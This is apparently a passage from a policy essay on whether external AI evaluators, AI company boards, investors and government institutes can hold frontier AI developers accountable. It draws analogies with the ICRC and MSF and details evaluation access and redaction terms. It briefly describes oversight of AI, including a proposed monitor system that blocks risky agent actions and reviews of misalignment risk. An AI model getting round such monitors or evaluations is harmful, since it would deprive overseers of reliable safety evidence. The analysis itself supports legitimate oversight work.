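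Registration gives an authority more precise control than expulsion does, because the authority can set terms for who works in its territory and what the organization says elsewhere. AI companies have begun to set terms for who works with them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends to work in OpenAI's offices. An evaluator's staff face nothing like the danger in Gaza, and a company has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets. But it could also use the screening to keep out the person most likely to find something embarrassing.

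### ICRC confidentiality and MSF's public witness

The ICRC handles this problem by saying little in public. When its delegates visit a prison, they ask to see all the prisoners, talk to them in private and come back later. They then report what they found to the authority that runs the prison. The authority can fix any problems they found without public embarrassment, which gives it a reason to let the delegates return.

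This confidentiality has limits. The ICRC may condemn violations publicly if they are serious and repeated, its delegates have witnessed or have reliable evidence of them, private approaches have failed, and publicity would help the victims. If a government publishes extracts from a confidential report, the ICRC may publish the whole report, so the government can't safely quote only the flattering parts.

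The ICRC's best-known silence came in 1942, when its leaders already knew that Germany was deporting and killing Jews. On October 14 the Committee met in Geneva to consider a public appeal about the treatment of civilians. The draft was mild and did not name Germany. Some members had supported it, but Philipp Etter, who also sat in the Swiss government, spoke against it, and the Committee decided not to issue the appeal. Members feared that it would achieve nothing and might endanger the ICRC's work for prisoners of war.

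Germany was letting ICRC delegates visit British, French and American prisoners of war, but it kept the delegates out of the concentration camps until almost the end of the war. An appeal that cautious might not have saved anyone, but the ICRC dropped it to protect its access to the prisoners of war, which did not help the people being murdered, whom it could not reach. The ICRC has since called its response to the Holocaust the greatest failure in its history.

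MSF took the opposite approach. Some of the French doctors who helped found it in 1971 had worked for the Red Cross during the Biafran war in Nigeria and disliked having to keep quiet. MSF treats speaking out about what its staff see as part of its work, though it stays silent when it judges that speaking out would do patients more harm.

That judgement is difficult even when the goal is clear. Suppose an agency treats 5,000 people a month, and a public accusation carries a 40 percent risk that the government will shut it out for a year. The expected loss is 24,000 treatments. If the accusation also has a 5 percent chance of ending a policy that endangers 500,000 people, it protects 25,000 people in expectation. These figures are close enough that a small error in either probability could reverse the decision.

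An AI evaluator usually gives up more by staying silent than the ICRC does. A private report can lead a company to fix a fault in its model, just as it can lead a prison to repair its water supply. But people outside the company also want to know whether its models are safe enough to build and release, and they can't learn that from a private report.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Evaluators have won better terms over time. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It later described these tests as pilots and research collaborations that nobody should call audits.

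Under a more recent arrangement, Anthropic could still veto a review or redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

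METR had better terms for the larger assessment it published in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The concern is reasonable, since a faster race could make everyone less safe. But details of how a company speeds up its research are also the best evidence of how fast it is moving, so a rule that protects them will tend to remove the most informative parts of a report like this one, even if the company applies it honestly. METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without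 revealing the redacted information.

METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during its 11-week assessment, for which it interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The work began in August, and most of it took place before October 15, when Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

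Even so, the public learned something it would not have learned from Anthropic. In August the company had publicly reported a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was literally consistent with this estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two.

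### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for the four evaluators, including disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but their jobs and terms differ.

Apollo has the clearest protection against censorship. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so OpenAI could nearly always find a permitted reason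 to object to an unwelcome finding. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction may therefore protect it more than the limit on OpenAI's reasons for requesting one.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". It lets readers see that a gap exists and how much it matters, but not what it contains.

Transluce's terms include a ban that is harder to work around. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's public findings will all concern released models, which other researchers can already test to some extent. The ban therefore covers the models the public is least likely to learn about elsewhere.

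The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. This resembles the ICRC's practice of reporting privately to people who can act. Private reporting is useful if the committee is willing to overrule management, but Transluce has no equivalent of the ICRC's right to go public after private approaches fail.

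Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI granted nine requests for old test results and refused the only request for a current model's training records, readers would learn more from the refusal than from the nine approvals.

Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI." Such work can make models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI.

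METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It therefore has considerable freedom in how it investigates, although OpenAI helped decide what it can examine.

### Who can talk to employees?

Outside evaluators need to talk to employees because staff may know about problems that no document mentions. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about her manager therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. ICRC delegates ask to interview prisoners without guards present for much the same reason.

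Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule fairly protects OpenAI from claims by employees who may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But there is often no other evidence for problems that people mention only in conversation.

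Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Who can end the work?

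A company can remove an evaluator by letting its agreement expire. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while negotiating the next assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

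METR's first industry-wide exercise, which produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, gave companies an even easier way out. Participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked the company which non-public information METR could disclose. It sent the companies the draft of the public report for their information, not for their approval.

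However, a company could withdraw at any point without a public note, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary. Four companies took part to the end. If six had joined and the two with the worst private reports had left, readers would have seen the same four names and had no way of knowing that the worst results were missing.

METR may have needed to let companies leave quietly to persuade any of them to join. A company with that option risks little by agreeing to an unfamiliar exercise, and METR gained access to four companies' internal models. But a silent exit damages a report more than a redaction that METR can disclose, because readers don't know to allow for it.

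METR has also acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies shaped its choices in the report. This admission is rare and valuable evidence because self-censorship usually leaves no record. It shows that an evaluator that takes no company money can still adjust its work to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates. It doesn't show that METR hid a danger or that a company threatened it.

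| Arrangement | What the company can withhold or block | What the evaluator can disclose about this | How the work can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, October 2026 | Any part, or the whole review | METR disclosed the veto and that there were no redactions | A single review of one document |
| METR's research acceleration assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic can withdraw access |
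| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions and refusals to confirm statements affect its conclusions | After four months, unless the two sides agree to more |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Refused requests, and restrictions that affected its conclusions | After six weeks, with a follow-up planned |
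| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Non-public information | Nothing about a company that left silently | A company could leave at any point |

Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators can choose their targets without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep working from one model release to the next, and test a system aggressively without risking their access. None of these arrangements meets all four conditions. The 2026 agreements mostly improve the publication terms, by letting evaluators describe the restrictions on what they publish.

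### What METR's staff can say

Evaluators also restrict what they say about companies. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Staff may discuss specific points that public evidence supports, such as a missing part of a company's safety policy. But outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task."

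Even a denial can reveal confidential information. If METR's staff denied having access to a new model in January and declined to comment in February, a listener could guess that they had since gained access. METR therefore uses codenames for unreleased models and shares information about them only with the researchers directly involved.

These rules help METR keep the companies' trust, but they also make its staff less useful in public debate. A legislator who asks a METR employee how close AI companies are to some dangerous ability may get a more guarded answer than a commentator with no inside knowledge would give. Redwood relies less on official access, so it can speak more freely, but it also knows less about what happens inside the companies.

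### Do evaluations mainly help companies' publicity?

Some critics within the AI safety movement think evaluators have become subordinate to the companies they test. They argue that companies can publicize outside testing to reassure the public without having to act on the findings. They also object that evaluators get the burden of proof backwards. In their view, a company building something that might kill everyone should have to show that it is safe, but evaluators work on the assumption that the company may continue until somebody demonstrates a danger.

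Gyges goes further and writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". There is no direct evidence of such a motive. A company could make the same announcement whether it wanted outside help with safety or good publicity, so the terms of the arrangement are a better guide to its motive than the announcement.

OpenAI's terms partly support the critics. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, Transluce said its access was not comparable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI into it and it chose credible evaluators.

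A favourable report reassures people too much if they don't know that the company could suppress a bad one. Suppose 10 percent of models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator detects half of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator can publish freely, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. If the company can suppress half of the bad findings and release clean reports instead, the chance falls only to about 7.7 percent. Readers who assume the evaluator was free to publish will think the model is safer than it is, and the company benefits from their mistake. Giving the evaluator the right to disclose redactions removes much of this benefit.

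METR's record is the strongest evidence against the charge that evaluators produce publicity. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of AI doing AI research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It criticized the small sample and the framing of a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the harsh published criticism did not end the relationship. But METR was criticizing the quality of an argument, and nobody yet knows how a company would react if an evaluator found that it had to cancel a profitable release.

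The other main defence is that evaluators are building the capacity to enforce future laws. Legislators can require outside testing much more easily if trained testers and workable methods already exist. In 1962, a scandal over birth defects created the political will in the United States to make drug makers prove that their products worked. The country already had a drug regulator that could enforce the rule. Illinois's audit requirement for 2028 similarly needs auditors who have practised before then.

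This defence depends on whether voluntary work leads to binding rules. If legislators conclude from it that the companies already have enough supervision, it could delay the laws it is supposed to prepare for. Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating plainly what they could not check, as Transluce and Apollo Research have promised to do. Before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or their findings had little effect on companies' decisions.

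Secrecy also limits how much capacity evaluators can build. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for anyone to verify or audit much yet, and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If a company redacts the most informative evidence, the few people who saw it may become better evaluators, but outside researchers can't check their reasoning or learn from their mistakes. A future regulator would then have to hire those people or start largely from scratch.

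## Can a safety-focused AI company hold its mission against investors and computing suppliers?

Evaluators need AI companies' permission to test their models, and the companies need money and chips from a few very large investors and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they develop AI to benefit humanity, and both let a separate body choose most or all of their directors. But they can't refuse investment the way MSF refuses government grants, because training frontier models costs far more than donors have ever given them.

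### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million in donations. Its researchers came to believe that they could build much better models by training them on more data with more computing power. Such training takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. A laboratory without those chips can still study AI safety, but only on weaker models or another organization's models.

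*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, these costs fell to 55 percent of revenue, but revenue had reached $16.3 billion. Anthropic therefore spent about $9 billion in six months, roughly three times MSF's income for all of 2025.

Anthropic also has to order computing capacity long before it knows how much it will need. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its commitments to all suppliers total roughly $900 billion over many years. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year from September 30, 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If Anthropic stopped selling its models for three months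 because it thought they were dangerous, it would still owe nearly $18 billion for that quarter, assuming even payments.

### Investors that are also suppliers and rivals

Much of Anthropic's capital comes from the companies it pays for computing. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) describes their overlapping roles. The table updates Rijo's figures from later filings and adds Broadcom, a chip maker.

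| Company | Investment in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to pay it | Sells Claude to its own customers | Makes competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 percent of the stock | At least $110.0 billion by 2036 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 13.4 percent of the stock | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, pledged in 2025 | At least $44.9 billion by 2033 | Yes | Yes |
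| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, pledged in 2025 | Paid indirectly, through companies that rent out its chips | No | No close rival to Claude |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of shares, bought in November 2026 | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | No | No |

Amazon and Microsoft are also customers and use Claude in some of their own products. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

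Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June (Bishop, 2026, *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*). It therefore has a strong interest in Anthropic's success, but it also wants customers to choose Amazon's own models. When chips are scarce, it could favour its own projects over Anthropic's, as far as its contracts allow.

Anthropic has reduced this risk by using several suppliers. The Herfindahl index for its minimum payments to the three cloud companies is about 0.38, the same concentration as 2.6 equal suppliers. Anthropic can also run its models on four kinds of chip and manages its capacity as a single pool, so it can move some work if a supplier fails to deliver. But only a few companies can supply computing on this scale, and they have other customers. Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, have also invested in OpenAI.

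The suppliers' financing can create pressure even if nobody makes a threat. According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Such a target works rather like an earmark for growth. If Anthropic held back a risky model and its revenue fell, it could lose the money just when it needed it.

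Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment. The loans carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent during a breach, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. At 9 percent, $1 billion borrowed for rent would grow to a debt of $1.56 billion after five years.

Anthropic redacted the revenue targets and many prices from the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how tightly these terms bind it. Zinner points out that the suppliers having contractual rights doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

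### OpenAI's board crisis

In March 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, set up a company under its control to raise investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion.

OpenAI's nonprofit board owed its duty to the mission, not to investors, and Microsoft had no seat on it. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

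The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without staff and chips, and Microsoft could hire the staff into a new team of its own and supply the chips. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they would have lost that sale if the company collapsed. But employees had other reasons to object to the dismissal, since the board barely explained it and many of them admired Altman.

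A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. So the crisis is good evidence that a mission board can lose a fight over who leads the company, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous release and could explain why.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept in 2025

OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to block the plan.

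On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, while employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

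The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also made her approval depend on several safeguards:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
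- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who did not serve on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The rule on safety goes further than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so the same people would largely be supervising themselves. Two directors who don't sit on both boards are unlikely to outvote the rest.

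The Foundation also has a lot to lose from a safety decision that hurts the company. At the $852 billion valuation mentioned earlier, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent would cost the Foundation about $22 billion. The Foundation could otherwise spend that money on good causes, so even directors who own no shares would find the delay harder to justify.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

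Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its main addition to this legal form is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special share that gives them no profits but lets them elect directors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for trustees to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Since February 2026, they have had the right to elect four of seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves.

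The trustees have been slow to use all of their power. They are entitled to elect a majority of the board, but a director they had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break most ties.

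In August, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he went easy on management as a trustee. But trustees who can hope for an executive job have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if they own none of its shares. A cooling-off period like the one proposed for evaluators would fix this.

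Critics complained for years that outsiders could not read the trust's rules. The Wall Street Journal made the same point in October in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its application to sell shares to the public.

That filing also shows that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees can advise the company and elect directors who share their concerns, but they can't stop a release themselves. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

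### What the November 2026 share offering changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which mostly separate money from power.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | Yes | 49.9 percent of the general shareholder vote |
| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
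| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Votes on a few limited matters |

The founders can therefore elect the other three directors even if public investors object, and selling more shares does not dilute the founders' majority. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. After most of the founders leave, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Even a hostile majority of shareholders would then need several years to replace the whole board.

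Amazon and Google have no more votes than before. Google's contract also caps its stake at 15 percent (Fortune, 2026). Rijo mentions a 12 percent cap for Amazon, which already holds 14.6 percent, so either the parties changed the cap or it doesn't count all of Amazon's shares.

These rules protect Anthropic well against a takeover or a shareholder revolt, but they give the founders a lot of power. The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, which gets advance notice when the trust appoints a new trustee.

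The listing did give small shareholders one new power, the ability to sue Anthropic for failing to balance its duties as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can bring such a suit. In a private company they need at least 2 percent of the shares, which would have been worth $30 billion at Anthropic's listing valuation, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. Any shareholder with that stake could sue, whether a charity that thinks Anthropic is neglecting safety or a hedge fund that thinks it is neglecting profit.

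The offering also made Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers' money. Seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public sale. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion of this in place of money they had promised to provide later if Anthropic met certain conditions. Anthropic no longer has to meet those conditions to get the money.

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion in total from the sales, enough to cover about 20 months of its computing commitments at the rate due over the next year. By Mowshowitz's count, it had another $131 billion on hand before the offering. It could probably afford to delay a dangerous model, even if the delay were expensive. But it would still need its suppliers, which it couldn't replace quickly however much it spent.

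### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic has also had to decide which governments' money to accept. In 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. But a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought nearly $500 million worth.

In July 2025 Wired published extracts from a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was not thrilled about it. But he thought that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without any of it. He concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

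Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of technology. He still opposed building large AI training centres in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government might seize or misuse them, and he wanted investors who had no say in the company. He also recognized that the hope of more money in later rounds could give these governments some influence over Anthropic, a problem that non-voting shares do not solve.

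Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's funding round that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that had already invested in OpenAI, helped lead another in February 2026. No published document shows that either fund attached a political condition, as the Saudi donor did in the agreement with Human Rights Watch. Anthropic can now raise money from public investors instead, so it has a weaker excuse for accepting a Gulf investment it has concerns about.

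### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Ownership rules help only if the company keeps its commitments when they become expensive. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

This promise was less generous than it sounded because the 20 percent applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and ten times as much by 2027, the promised 20 units would be only 2 percent of the 2027 total.

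Even so, the team apparently did not get its share. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

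OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. It later said the 20 percent had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just this team. That is a possible reading, but the promise had appeared in the team's announcement and had helped to recruit for it. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders check either version. An aid agency that spent an earmarked grant on something else would have to answer to the donor, but nobody outside OpenAI could enforce this promise.

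### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more capable, and a pause in training if safeguards didn't keep up. Anthropic was supposed to make that decision through the policy before competition or a large contract could influence it.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with a more conditional one. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports and outside reviews. According to Time, Anthropic would now consider a delay if it were ahead of its competitors and thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe.

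Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Mowshowitz finds the same reasoning in Anthropic's application to sell shares, where the company treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together.

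This argument has some merit, because if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the most powerful models. Aid agencies in the Goma camps faced a similar problem, since any agency that left could be replaced. But competitors already existed in 2023, and a promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing would hurt the company. A company that can revise its promise at that point has told the public little more than what it currently intends to do.

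No public evidence shows that an investor asked for the change. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier, but as with the soda taxes, the timing doesn't prove influence. Competition alone could explain the revision, although Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing also make a pause more expensive each year. The company seems better at refusing particular uses of its models than at promising to stop building them. In the same month as the revision, it accepted a costly dispute with the US government rather than drop its limits on military uses of Claude.

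### Staff who own shares

Employees at AI companies decide which tests to run and how to describe the results, and many own shares in their company. Suppose a safety researcher has $5 million in shares, and reporting a serious flaw would delay a model and cut the share price by 10 percent. The report would cost the researcher $500,000. The researcher might honestly come to believe that the flaw was minor.

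A company can also use shares to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized, and the company released former employees from the agreements and said it would not take their shares.

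Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove the direct link between their findings and their wealth, though they might still worry about their jobs. But if they earned much less than colleagues who made the models more capable, some of the best researchers would change jobs. Companies could avoid this by paying cash equal to the shares' expected value, but that would be expensive when the share price is rising quickly.

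Paying safety staff in cash would not change the incentives of Anthropic's founders, who have the most power. Even after the donations they have pledged, they would keep about $4 billion each on average at the offer price. The pledges could also make it harder for them to approve a costly delay, because they might tell themselves that charities would suffer. The trust is supposed to provide directors who are free of this conflict. But if Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust, the people who own the most shares can still make the final decision.

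### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to do safety research without these commercial pressures. As a nonprofit, it has no shareholders to pay. It started with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving.

LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. If another company's AI agent proposed an action, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if that probability were too high. LawZero could therefore make other companies' models safer without competing with them for customers.

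LawZero's budget limits how far it can test this idea. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, $30 million would pay for less than 15 hours of computing. A system that evaluates a frontier model's actions may not need to be as large as that model, but it must be able to interpret those actions. If that takes a similar amount of computing power, LawZero will need help from a government, a very rich donor or the AI companies.

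LawZero's funding also has ties to the AI industry. Tallinn was one of Anthropic's first investors, and Schmidt Sciences gets its money from Eric Schmidt, who made his fortune at Google. These donors have no shares in LawZero and cannot profit from its work, so it has much less reason than Anthropic to hurry. But even if Scientist AI works, it can protect the public only if companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI agree to use it or a law requires them to.

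## What happens when a government is the funder, the customer or the evaluator?

Governments can require AI companies to accept outside testing, and can pay evaluators so that the evaluators need no money from those companies. But governments also buy AI models and compete for AI companies' investment, so they have their own conflicts of interest.

### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. Britain's is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. No act of Parliament or Congress created either institute, so the minister in charge can change its job without a vote.

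The British institute has far more money than the American one. DSIT planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over the last three years of the plan, this would raise the budget to £100 million a year. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, about an eighth of £60 million.

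The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. It therefore needs less help from AI companies than METR does. But it still needs their consent to test unreleased models, and it describes its access to these models as part of "close collaborations with AI companies". It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, DSIT.

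Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. In February, Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to test American and foreign models, serve as the industry's main contact in government, and resist foreign regulation of American technology.

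The British change narrowed what the institute studies. The American change is more worrying because CAISI now has to promote the interests of companies whose models it tests. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974 largely for that reason.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
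|---|---|---|
| Parent | Science ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Budget | £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised in 2026 | Up to $10 million in 2024 |
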